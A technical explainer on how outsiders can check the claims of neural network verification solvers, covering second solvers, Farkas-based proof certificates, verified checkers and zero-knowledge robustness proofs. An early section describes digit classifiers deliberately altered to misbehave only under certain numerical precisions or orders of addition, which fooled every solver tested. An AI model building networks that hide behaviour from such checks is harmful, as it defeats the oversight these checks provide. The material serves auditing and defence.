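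In 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the general-purpose optimisation software that some solvers call. Szász and colleagues later tried that attack on ten configurations of eight solvers. The attack worked on three of the eight configurations that gave a usable result, and those three all relied on some form of optimisation. It did not work on solvers based purely on bound propagation.

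None of the ten configurations passed all of the newer tests. Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of a small classifier of handwritten digits. Two behave differently depending on the numerical precision of the machine running them, and three depending on the order in which it adds numbers. The altered networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in a harmless environment and 0.11% in a harmful one. The solvers judged whether the networks were robust around each of 100 images, and a configuration failed if it declared the network robust around even one of them.

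| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that failed | Environments in which it misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 precisions |
| Order of addition, easy for solvers | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The eight environments combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed at once). In one set-up, increasing the batch size from one to ten switched off the bad behaviour. According to Szász and colleagues, the four configurations that passed the harder test did so by luck, since nothing in their methods guarantees a pass.

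These results are alarming, but the networks were deliberately built as traps for the solvers, so the tests don't estimate how often solvers are wrong about networks without such traps. No environment tested triggered the hardest trap. The solvers come from papers published between 2017 and 2022, and all were built to bound a network's output in real-number arithmetic, although DeepZ and DeepPoly were also claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic.

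If a regulator suspects a company of carelessness but not deceit, a published margin resolves most of the concern about rounding. If the regulator suspects deceit, a proof has little value without a full description of the machine, software and batch size in use, and a solver that takes them into account. Szász and colleagues expect that solvers will need strong assumptions of this kind, but they do not offer such a solver. As an alternative, they mention using fixed-point arithmetic for the network itself, which keeps rounding errors within known limits.

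### Running a second solver

The simplest remedy is to run the query again with a different solver. Anyone with the network file can now do this fairly easily, because all entrants use the same formats and, in 2026, the competition's organisers published their evaluation platform, which runs entries on an ordinary server. An outsider can expect somewhat worse performance than in the competition, because many teams tune their settings to the benchmarks.

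A second solver is good at catching bugs that only the first one has. If it finds a counterexample that works on replay, the property is false. It can also reveal that the first solver misread the property, which was a real danger when every team wrote its own program for reading VNN-LIB. Version 2.0 comes with readers in several programming languages. These should remove most disagreements about what a file means, but two solvers that use the same reader will also share its bugs.

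The second solver often returns no answer. In a 2026 benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor drone controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties, and no other solver proved any. On the image classifiers trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. An outsider using PyRAT to check α,β-CROWN's results could have confirmed at most six of its 27 proofs.

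Agreement between two solvers is also weaker evidence when they have a common origin. SuperSimple uses the same library for computing bounds as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause both to give wrong answers. Another entrant, n2v, is a rewrite of NNV by the same laboratory. Vibecheck has its own code, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It came second with no recorded wrong answers, which suggests that independent code has become easy to obtain. Its methods are less independent, since they include a version of the bound optimisation used in α,β-CROWN. PyRAT would be a better second solver for the problems it can finish, because it encloses the possible values in a different kind of geometric shape, and its developers say that it accounts for floating-point rounding when run on a CPU.

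Two unrelated solvers can agree on a wrong answer if they share an assumption. In two of the four tests by Szász and colleagues, every configuration failed, so any two of them would have agreed on the wrong answer. A second solver also checks the same property on the same network file, so it cannot detect that the company deployed a different network or chose a property that is too weak.

A much cruder check would have exposed four of the five altered networks, because their accuracy on ordinary labelled test images fell almost to zero in a harmful environment. An outsider with access to the deployed system should therefore run such tests and search for counterexamples on that system, as well as running a second solver on the file.

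## Proof certificates that an outsider can check

Running a second solver repeats the hardest part of the work, and on difficult queries the second solver often fails to finish. With a proof certificate, the first solver records why it answered UNSAT, and the outsider runs a checker, a much smaller program that goes through the record step by step. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula published in 1997, divides the work the same way. The producer does the difficult search, and the recipient only checks the proof. The recipient does not have to trust the producer or know how the search went, because a faulty proof fails the check.

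Isac and colleagues added proof certificates to the solver Marabou in 2022, when they knew of no other neural network solver that could produce them. The certificates combine the case splitting described earlier with Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear equations.

### Farkas' lemma

Suppose that a + b = 5, a − b = 1, and a is at most 2. Adding the two equations gives 2a = 6, so a would have to be 3, which violates the bound. Anyone told to add the two equations can confirm in seconds that the three conditions have no common solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some choice of multipliers makes the equations add up to an obvious contradiction.

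Marabou writes its equations and bounds in the form

```
A·V = 0     and     l <= V <= u
```

Here V is the list of variables, each row of A holds the coefficients of one equation, and l and u list the lower and upper bounds. The evidence that no solution exists is a vector w with one multiplier for each equation. Multiplying every equation by its entry in w and adding the results gives a single new equation, in which each variable v_i has some coefficient c_i and the total is 0. The checker then computes the largest value that the left side of this equation can reach:

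```
(sum of c_i * u_i  where c_i > 0)  +  (sum of c_i * l_i  where c_i < 0)
```

If this value is negative, the left side can never equal 0, so no values of the variables satisfy all the equations and bounds.

The recipient relies only on that last argument, which is school algebra. The deeper half of the lemma, that a suitable w exists whenever there is no solution, matters to the producer. Isac and colleagues showed that the solver can build w while it runs by tracking how it has combined the equations.

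### The toy network's certificate

For the toy network of two ReLUs, the query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between −1 and 1. If f2 stands for the output of the second ReLU, the linear parts of the network give three equations:

```
e1:   x1 - x2 - b1 = 0
e2:   -2*f1 - b2 = 0
e3:   f2 - y = 0
```

Since y equals f2, the query also requires f2 to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. These equations and bounds do not yet contradict each other, because nothing connects b1 with f1 or b2 with f2. Those connections are the ReLUs, and the solver brings them in by splitting into cases. The splits form a proof tree with one branch for each phase of a ReLU and a contradiction at the end of every branch, called a leaf:

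```
first ReLU inactive  (b1 <= 0, f1 = 0)                    leaf 1:  [-1, 0, 0]
first ReLU active    (b1 >= 0, e4: b1 - f1 = 0)
    second ReLU inactive  (b2 <= 0, f2 = 0)               leaf 2:  "f2"
    second ReLU active    (b2 >= 0, e5: b2 - f2 = 0)      leaf 3:  [-2, 1, 0, -2, 0]
```

At leaf 1, the vector instructs the checker to multiply e1 by −1 and ignore the other two equations. The result is −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. With x1 at least 2, x2 at most 1 and b1 at most 0, the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot be 0. Leaf 2 needs no vector, since f2 cannot be 0 and at least 0.25 at the same time, and the certificate simply names the variable. Leaf 3 combines three equations:

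```
-2 * e1:     -2*x1 + 2*x2 + 2*b1                  = 0
 1 * e2:                         - 2*f1  - b2     = 0
-2 * e4:                  - 2*b1 + 2*f1           = 0
sum:         -2*x1 + 2*x2                - b2     = 0
```

The sum can be rewritten as b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, which is at most −2·2 + 2·1 = −2. This branch requires b2 to be at least 0, so it is impossible too. Every input falls into one of the three cases, so no input puts y in the forbidden band.

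The solver builds the last vector step by step. It derives from e1 that b1 is at least 1, and stores the vector [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] as the justification. It then uses e4 to derive the same bound for f1, with the vector [1, 0, 0, 1, 0]. Equation e2 then implies that b2 is at most −2, so the solver multiplies the vector for f1 by −2 and adds 1 for e2, which gives [−2, 1, 0, −2, 0]. A real run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory. Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound.

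A query can have many valid certificates of different sizes. If the solver had split on the second ReLU first, two leaves would have been enough. With the second ReLU active, b2 equals f2 and must be at least 0.25, but b2 also equals −2·f1, which can't be positive because f1 is a ReLU output and is never negative. That branch therefore closes without a split on the first ReLU.

The multipliers don't have to be exactly right either. Suppose rounding had turned the last vector into [−2, 1, 0, −1.999, 0]. The terms in b1 and f1 would no longer cancel completely, leaving an extra 0.001·b1 − 0.001·f1 in the sum. Since b1 is at most 4 and f1 is at least 0, the left side could rise from −2 to at most −1.996, which is still negative. A solver can therefore search with fast, rounded arithmetic, and a checker that uses exact arithmetic can turn the result into a proof, provided that the maximum of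 the left side is far enough below 0.

### What the checker has to do

The checker reads the query and the proof tree and performs the following steps:

1. It confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLUs at the top of the tree are those of the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU that occurs in the query, and it updates the bounds and equations for each branch.
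3. At each leaf, it combines the equations as the vector prescribes and confirms that the result is a contradiction.

The second step prevents a dishonest or faulty solver from leaving out a case. If the certificate for the toy network contained only leaves 1 and 2, the checker would find a split with a missing branch and reject the certificate.

Solvers also often deduce bounds from a ReLU itself, and no combination of equations justifies these. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5, because b never exceeds its ReLU. Practical certificates record each such deduction as a lemma, with a vector that proves the bound on f and the name of the rule that transfers it to b. The producer and recipient must agree beforehand on the permitted rules, and the checker confirms that each lemma follows one of them.

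This procedure does not involve searching, choosing where to split or guessing which bounds will be useful, the tasks that account for most of a solver's complexity. It also requires no division, which helps keep the checker's rounding errors small.

### The first test, on collision-avoidance networks

Isac and colleagues tried the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties per network. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates for these contained over 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query. Writing the certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the queries. Several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds were switched off because the certificates did not support them yet, so the 5.7% does not include the resulting loss of speed.

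The check failed on 77 of the 1.46 million leaves, but a certificate is complete only if all its leaves pass. The failures were spread over 16 of the 113 queries, so about one certificate in seven was incomplete as first written. One query accounted for many of the failures, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations are numerically delicate.

When the check fails at a leaf, that part of the search is unproved and could contain a counterexample. Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logical formulas with arithmetic. Such solvers typically avoid rounding. cvc5 confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none of the 77 had a solution, so Marabou's answers were correct and the errors were only in the vectors it recorded.

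This repair works because the splits above a leaf have already fixed the phases of many ReLUs, which makes the leaf much easier to solve than the full query. cvc5 is far too slow for whole networks, and in later experiments it did not solve a single ACAS Xu query within two hours. A slow, exact solver can therefore complement a fast one that rounds. An outsider who receives a certificate with a few bad leaves can ask for separate proofs of those leaves instead of rejecting the whole result.

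### A checker with its own proof

The first checker was a C++ program that calculated with rounded numbers, and nobody had proved that it was free of bugs. A sceptical recipient could therefore ask why it deserved more trust than the solver. The checker is smaller, which is a good but inconclusive reason to trust it more.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues gave a stronger answer in 2025 in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks. The team wrote a new checker in Imandra and used Imandra to prove that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. They argue that proving the same for Marabou would be close to infeasible, because a mature solver is a large and complicated library.

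The proof works by induction on the tree, from the leaves up to the root. For a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma. For a split, it shows that the two branches cover every case. Any assignment that satisfies f = ReLU(b) has either b ≤ 0 and f = 0, or b ≥ 0 and f = b, so any solution to the query would also be a solution to one of the branches. Imandra calculates with unlimited precision, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

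Desmartin and colleagues tested the new checker on certificates from two small networks, a vehicle collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. They used the 456 certificates smaller than 5 megabytes and left out 50 larger ones. Both the old checker and the new one accepted all 456.

| Network | Marabou solves the query | Old checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predictor, 137 ReLUs | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
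| Robot controller, 32 ReLUs | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker took more than four times as long as the solver, whereas in proof-carrying code, checking a proof is supposed to take less work than producing it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen to make proofs easier. Faster data structures might reduce the checking time. Half a minute per query is no obstacle for a regulator with a few hundred certificates of this size, but these networks are much smaller than those of ACAS Xu.

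The theorem does not cover the checker's handling of ReLU lemmas, which Desmartin and colleagues have programmed but not proved correct. They therefore switched the lemmas off in Marabou for their experiments. Solvers need these lemmas to handle larger queries, so recipients cannot yet use a fully verified checker on certificates for larger networks.

### Making certificates smaller

Certificates take up a lot of memory even for ACAS Xu. Each vector can have as many entries as the query has equations, roughly 600 for these networks, and a certificate contains hundreds of thousands of vectors. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran Marabou on the 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 57 of them ran out of memory.

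Much of what the solver stores is useless, because it records every lemma as soon as it learns it and many lemmas play no part in any contradiction. Each time the solver closes a leaf, it traces back from the bounds the final vector used to the lemmas that supplied them, then to the lemmas those depended on, and so on. It deletes the rest once it has finished that part of the tree.

A second step removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. At leaf 3 of the toy network, the left side could reach at most −2, although any maximum below 0 would have been enough. Suppose the query had allowed x2 to go up to 1.5, and the solver had used a lemma to lower this bound to 1. With the original bound, the maximum is −2·2 + 2·1.5 = −1, which is still negative, so the solver can drop the lemma and everything that only this lemma depended on.

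On six sets of test queries, the two steps together reduced the average number of vectors in a certificate by 37% to 82%. For ACAS Xu, the average fell from about 302,000 to 53,000, mostly because of the first step. The file on disk may shrink by a different proportion than the vector count. Checking became 29% to 88% faster, while solving took up to 24% longer. The first step alone saved enough memory that Marabou no longer ran out on any ACAS Xu query, which raised the number of UNSAT results with a certificate from 82 to 107. The remaining 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

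The largest network in these tests classified handwritten digits and had seven layers of 250 ReLUs. On the queries that every version of the method solved, Marabou took an average of 21 minutes per query. Checking the original certificates took 27 minutes, so the recipient had more work than the producer. After both steps had reduced the certificates, checking took less than four and a half minutes.

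### A standard format and an independent checker

Marabou wrote its certificates in its own format, which only programs written for Marabou could read. A regulator that received certificates from several solvers would have needed a separate checker for each, probably written by that solver's developers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) address this with PICID, a new solver built on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent team had already developed a checker for Alethe, called Carcara, for purposes unrelated to neural networks. Carcara uses exact arithmetic, is open source and is much smaller than PICID, though nobody has formally proved it correct. A recipient who distrusts Carcara could use existing software to translate Alethe proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle and check them again there.

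An Alethe file is a list of lines. The first lines state the assumptions, which are the network's equations, the bounds and the ReLUs. Each later line derives a new fact from earlier ones by a named rule, and the last line derives a contradiction. Farkas' lemma is one of the rules, in a form that requires a multiplier for every bound as well as for every equation. For leaf 3 of the toy network, the complete calculation is:

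```
(-2*x1 + 2*x2 - b2)  +  2*(x1 - 2)  +  2*(1 - x2)  +  1*(b2 - 0)   =   -2
```

The first bracket combines the equations and must be 0. The other three brackets are bounds, written so that none can be negative. The sum therefore cannot be negative, but all the variables cancel and it comes to −2. PICID calculates these extra multipliers without rounding.

PICID also uses its proofs to search faster. The only ReLU assumption used in the contradiction at leaf 1 was that the first ReLU is inactive. The solver can therefore treat that ReLU as active for the rest of the query, whatever it assumes about the others. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, such conclusions can rule out large parts of the tree. On queries that all versions solved, PICID reached UNSAT results between 2.3 and 5 times as fast, on average, as the version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs.

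Isac and colleagues ran PICID on four benchmarks from the solver competition. The table gives the results for the version that runs on a single processor core.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | UNSAT answers | No proof written | Proof accepted | Accepted with holes | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 95 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| Controllers (Cersyve) | 64 to 198 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
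| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 246 | 46 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 to 1,024 | 209 | 8 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 558 | 54 | 500 | 2 | 2 |

Isac and colleagues report that Carcara fully accepted just over 99% of the proofs that PICID wrote (500 of 504). An outsider might prefer to count the share of all PICID's UNSAT answers that came with a complete proof, which is about 90% (500 of 558). For most of the other 58, PICID wrote no proof because its preprocessing had already settled the query. A second version of PICID, which splits each query among 16 processor cores, solved more queries, but Carcara ran out of time or memory on 12 of its certificates. If these count as failures, the acceptance rate for that version is 97%.

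A "hole" is a step that the solver marks as unproved. Before PICID writes a vector, it tests whether the vector leads to a contradiction, and if the test fails, it writes a hole instead. On one controller query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof for this wrong answer contained holes marking the parts of the search where the error could have occurred. A reader could therefore tell from the certificate alone that the answer might be wrong, which would not have been possible with a bare UNSAT answer.

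However, Carcara did not reject that proof, but reported that it had holes and that all the other steps were correct. A company could truthfully state that "the independent checker found no incorrect step" in a proof of a false claim. A recipient should therefore treat a certificate with a hole as incomplete until someone has proved the missing step. The two rejected proofs belong to controller queries that only PICID answered. Without a valid proof or a counterexample, nobody knows whether those answers are right.

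### NeuralSAT's certificates

NeuralSAT, fourth in the 2026 competition, can also write proofs. Duong and Nguyen presented its certificates and a checker for them in 2025. According to Isac and colleagues, whose PICID is a direct competitor, these proofs are shorter and less detailed than PICID's. Each leaf lacks the multipliers that would make the contradiction obvious, so the checker has to find it by calling a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). The solver is complex and works with rounded numbers, so the recipient has to trust a program with some of the same weaknesses as NeuralSAT.

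NeuralSAT is much faster than PICID, but its proofs take the recipient longer to check. On the 180 ACAS Xu queries, NeuralSAT gave 135 UNSAT answers, taking an average of 76 seconds each, while PICID gave 95, taking an average of 631 seconds each. Of NeuralSAT's 135 answers, 80 came with a certificate. The checker accepted 58 of these and ran out of time or memory on the other 22. On queries that all the solvers in the comparison could handle, checking took an average of 731 seconds for NeuralSAT and 114 for PICID. The comparison is narrow because, for technical reasons, Isac and colleagues could generate NeuralSAT's proofs for only this benchmark.

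The four checkers differ in what a recipient has to take on trust:

| Checker | Arithmetic | Proved correct | Largest networks in the tests described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Rounded | No | 1,750 ReLUs | Accepted 97 of 113 ACAS Xu certificates in full |
| Imandra | Exact | Yes, except ReLU lemmas | 137 ReLUs | Accepted all 456 certificates under 5 megabytes |
| NeuralSAT's own | Rounded | No | 300 ReLUs | Accepted 58 of 80 |
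| Carcara, for PICID | Exact | No | 1,024 ReLUs | Accepted 500 of 504 |

PICID with Carcara seems the best compromise for a regulator choosing among these today. Carcara comes from a separate team, uses exact arithmetic and has handled hundreds of certificates for networks of modest but practical size. Imandra offers the strongest guarantee for very small networks.

Some researchers avoid certificates by proving the solver itself correct, so that its UNSAT answers need no further check. Rocq-NN-Roll, presented in 2026, is a solver written and verified inside the proof assistant Rocq. Isac and colleagues note in *PICID* that it can handle networks of only a few neurons. Other researchers have proved that the mathematical rules used in bound propagation are sound. This guards against mistakes in the method, but anyone who receives a particular result still has to trust the program that applied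 the rules.

### Why the fastest solvers do not write certificates

A tree that splits on all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would have 2³⁰⁰ leaves, a number with 91 digits. The certificates in the 2022 test averaged only about 13,000 leaves because the solver could close most branches early, which is not guaranteed. Deleting unnecessary lemmas or learning from contradictions makes typical certificates smaller, but unless NP equals coNP, some queries have no short certificate. For those queries, a recipient has to either accept a very large file or trust the solver's result without a certificate.

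The solvers that do best in the competition rely heavily on bound propagation, which depends on straight-line approximations of ReLUs. PICID does not use these approximations because each would need its own proof, and Isac and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot match the best solvers. They plan to add such proofs. Until someone does, a company with a larger network may have to choose between a solver that can finish and one whose answer an outsider can check.

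The activation function, the non-linear function in each layer, imposes a similar restriction. Farkas' lemma works on linear pieces, so these certificates suit functions made of straight segments. PICID supports only ReLU. Marabou's certificates also cover a few similar functions, such as max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid cannot be split into linear pieces, so solvers approximate them, and Marabou does not write proofs for its approximations. The certificates also cannot cover the attention layers of transformers, and none of those described here concerns a language model.

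### What a recipient still has to trust

Before the search begins, a solver preprocesses the query by translating the network into equations, simplifying them and tightening the bounds. Neither Marabou nor PICID writes a proof for this stage, so the certificate starts from the simplified query. If a bug in the preprocessing made a bound too tight, the solver could exclude a real counterexample and then produce a valid certificate for the wrong query.

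Preprocessing can also settle a query without producing a certificate, as it did for 54 of PICID's answers. The same would probably happen with the toy network, since the four lines of interval arithmetic in the first section already prove that y is 0. These queries tend to be the easiest, and another solver could often confirm them quickly. Still, with present tools, a company could not keep a promise to provide a certificate for every UNSAT result.

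The translation into equations deserves the same caution. The theorem about the Imandra checker starts from a list of equations, bounds and ReLUs, and does not establish that this list describes the network the company trained or the property it announced. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to cover the translation, starting with Vehicle, a language for writing readable properties. Until then, a careful recipient would generate the equations independently from the network and property files and compare them with those in the certificate. This comparison would catch swapped weights or a wrongly negated property, but it is difficult if preprocessing has rearranged the equations.

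Exact checking does not remove the rounding problem described in the previous section either. Isac and colleagues point out in their work on proof minimisation that solvers assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. A certificate that passes an exact check proves a fact about that version, so a network altered to misbehave only under a particular order of addition could still have a valid certificate.

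Finally, the recipient needs the weights. An Alethe file lists the equations it uses, including the weights, so a company that publishes one may reveal much of the network. The company could show the file to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to rely on the auditor's report. To let anyone check the result without seeing the weights, the company would have to prove in some other way that it holds a valid certificate, which is the aim of zero-knowledge proofs.

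## Zero-knowledge proofs that keep the weights secret

Companies often treat the weights as a trade secret, so they may refuse to give an outsider the equations needed to check a proof certificate. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) give two further reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knows the weights can design stronger attacks and may be able to recover information about the training data. In one of their examples, a hospital has a network that estimates a patient's risk from reported symptoms. Anyone deciding whether to use it would want evidence that a typing error in the symptoms does not change the estimate. But publishing the weights could expose health records, which the US privacy law HIPAA protects.

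A zero-knowledge proof can resolve this conflict because it proves cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret data behind it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Here the secret data are the weights, and the statement might be that the network is locally robust around one image. Cryptographers call the company the prover and the outsider the verifier.

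### Committing to a secret network

The company starts by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes the secret model without revealing it. In a simple version, the company attaches a long random number to the file of weights and publishes a digital fingerprint of the combined file. The commitment is *binding* if the company cannot find a different network with the same fingerprint, and *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about the weights from it. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it someone who suspected the company of copying a public network could compute that network's fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

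A commitment prevents the company from proving properties of two different networks while claiming that they are the same one. It does not show that the company uses the committed network in its product, a question the next section covers.

Zero-knowledge proofs about networks need a more flexible commitment that lets the company prove facts about the hidden numbers. A common method turns these numbers into a polynomial. The company can then reveal the polynomial's value at one point and prove that it agrees with the commitment.

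Suppose the company has committed to f(x) = x + 2, g(x) = x + 3 and h(x) = x² + 5x + 6, and wants to prove that h is the product of f and g. The outsider picks a random number, say 10. The company reveals f(10) = 12, g(10) = 13 and h(10) = 156, and the outsider confirms that 12 × 13 = 156. If the company had instead committed to x² + 6x + 5 for h, the value at 10 would have been 165 and the check would have failed. The two quadratics agree only at x = 1, so the false claim would have passed only if the outsider had picked 1. Real systems pick from a set of roughly 10⁷⁶ numbers. They also mask the revealed values with further random numbers, because even 12 and 13 reveal something about f and g. Usually, software derives the outsider's number from the commitments by a fixed rule, so the company can write the proof once and anyone can check it later.

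A zero-knowledge proof system is sound if a company with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing this with the soundness of the method that produced the result. An outsider needs both, because if the method is unsound, a sound zero-knowledge proof shows only that the company followed it correctly.

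### PANDA, step by step

Zhong and colleagues, at Yale and the University of Illinois, built PANDA, a system that proves local robustness in zero knowledge. It is based on CROWN, the solver that bounds each ReLU with two straight lines. CROWN suits this use because it avoids the exponential growth of case splitting. Its running time grows in proportion to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight.

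The procedure has seven steps:

1. The company and the outsider agree on the public part of the statement, which consists of the input, the radius around it, the network's architecture and the claim about the output. For a classifier, the claim is that a rival label's score never exceeds the original label's score.
2. The company runs CROWN on its own computers, using whole numbers in place of decimals. It keeps a transcript with the lines for every neuron, the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, and every matrix calculated along the way.
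3. It commits to the weights and to everything in the transcript.
4. It proves that each matrix multiplication and addition in the transcript is correct, by a more elaborate version of the polynomial check above.
5. It proves the comparisons by looking them up in public tables.
6. It proves that the two lines for each neuron really enclose the activation function.
7. It proves that the final bound satisfies the claim.

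The outsider checks all the proofs and rejects the result if one is wrong or missing.

CROWN must separate the positive and negative entries of each matrix, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. This requires comparisons, but proof systems of this kind handle addition and multiplication easily and cannot directly check whether a number is positive. PANDA uses a public table that lists each possible number with its positive part, such as (−3, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The company proves that its committed pairs all occur in the table, without revealing which rows they match. It proves that a number is at least 0 in the same way, with a table of the integers from 0 to the largest possible value.

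Any search in CROWN, such as the one for good lines around a curved activation function, happens in step 2, outside the zero-knowledge proof. The proof only confirms the result. As with proof certificates, a bug in the company's copy of CROWN cannot cause the outsider to accept a wrong calculation, but the outsider has to trust the checking program.

### Checking the lines around an activation function

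The sixth step is the hardest because a line must be valid over a whole interval, which contains infinitely many points. Zhong and colleagues show that checking a few points is enough.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. CROWN's upper bound is the line through the end points of the graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3). Its lower bound is a line through the origin with slope 0 or 1. The slope here is 1 because 3 is further from zero than −1.

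```
upper line:  0.75*z + 0.75     at z = -1:  0 = ReLU(-1)
                               at z =  3:  3 = ReLU(3)

lower line:  a*z, with a = 1   a*(a - 1) = 1*0 = 0
```

The graph of a ReLU only bends upwards, so a straight line that meets it at both ends of an interval cannot pass below it in between. At z = 0, for instance, the line is at 0.75 and the ReLU is at 0. Two equations, one for each end, therefore establish the upper bound for the whole interval. The lower bound is either 0 or z, and neither is ever greater than ReLU(z). To show that the lower bound has one of these forms, the company proves that its slope a satisfies a·(a − 1) = 0, which is true only if a is 0 or 1, and that it has no constant term.

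If the company tried to use the tighter line 0.5z + 0.5, the line would pass the check at −1 but fail at the other end, where it gives 2 instead of 3. The outsider would reject the proof without learning the slope or the interval, because the company has committed to these numbers without revealing them.

Some networks use S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. The gap between a line and such a curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve is exactly as steep as the line. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so four checks are enough. For tanh on the same interval from −1 to 3, a line with slope 0.8 needs checks at the two ends and at about −0.48 and 0.48:

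| z | tanh(z) | 0.8z + 0.1 | 0.8z + 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.70 | −0.75 |
| −0.48 | −0.45 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.45 |

The line 0.8z + 0.1 is above the curve at all four points, so it is a valid upper bound. The line 0.8z + 0.05 is above the curve at both ends but below it at 0.48, so a check of only the ends would accept an invalid bound.

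Secrecy adds a complication. If one of the two inner points lies outside the interval, the line does not have to be above the curve there. But if the company announced which points it was leaving out, it would reveal something about the interval, which depends on the secret weights. For an upper bound, PANDA therefore applies the same condition to the right-hand point in every case:

```
(u - z2) * (line at z2  -  curve at z2)  >=  0
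```

Here u is the upper end of the interval and z2 is the right-hand point. When z2 lies inside the interval, u − z2 is positive, so the line must be at or above the curve. The condition rejects some valid lines when z2 lies outside the interval, but Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN chooses always satisfy it.

### What the proofs cost

Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA on one processor core, mostly with handwritten-digit classifiers. Layer counts include the output layer, and width means the width of each hidden layer.

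| Network | Activation | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers, width 20 | ReLU | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| Digits, 3 layers, width 1,024 | ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers, width 1,024 | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers, width 1,024 | tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |
| Medical queries, 2 layers, width 128 | ReLU | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |

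The four-layer digit networks have 2.9 million parameters. On networks of width 1,024, proving took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN, and checking took 20 to 50 times as long. An outsider who had the weights could rerun CROWN on the largest ReLU network in under half a second, so the extra time comes from keeping the weights secret. Comparisons take up most of the company's time. In a breakdown for a three-layer ReLU network of width 1,024, table lookups took 62% of the proving time and matrix arithmetic took 8%.

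Each proof covers the neighbourhood of only one input. A proof takes 226 seconds to generate and occupies 17 megabytes, so proofs for 100 images would take one core more than six hours and occupy 1.7 gigabytes. The company could spread the work over many cores, but it still could not cover every image a customer might submit.

PANDA also cannot prove anything that CROWN cannot. CROWN is incomplete, and Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on inputs for which CROWN had already succeeded. CROWN succeeded on nearly all the images tried with the digit networks, but on only 3 of 100 inputs to a classifier from the 2025 solver competition that distinguishes human from machine-written text. Zhong and colleagues warn that companies could present such certificates selectively, for example by publishing these three proofs without mentioning the other 97 inputs. One safeguard is to let the outsider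 choose the inputs and the radius, and to require the company to report every failed attempt.

### Rounding and the remaining gaps in secrecy

Zero-knowledge proofs usually work with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies each decimal by a scaling factor and rounds the result. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) describes this loss of precision as a general problem for zero-knowledge proofs about AI models.

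With a scaling factor of 100, for example, the system stores 0.75 as 75. Multiplying 75 by itself gives 5,625, which represents 0.5625 with a scaling factor of 10,000. To get back to a factor of 100, the company divides by 100 and drops the remainder, which leaves 56, or 0.56. It then proves that it rounded correctly by committing to the remainder and showing that 5,625 = 100 × 56 + 25, with the remainder between 0 and 99. If 0.5625 was an upper bound, the true value could exceed the rounded bound of 0.56. A large network has millions of such roundings, and their effects can accumulate from layer to layer.

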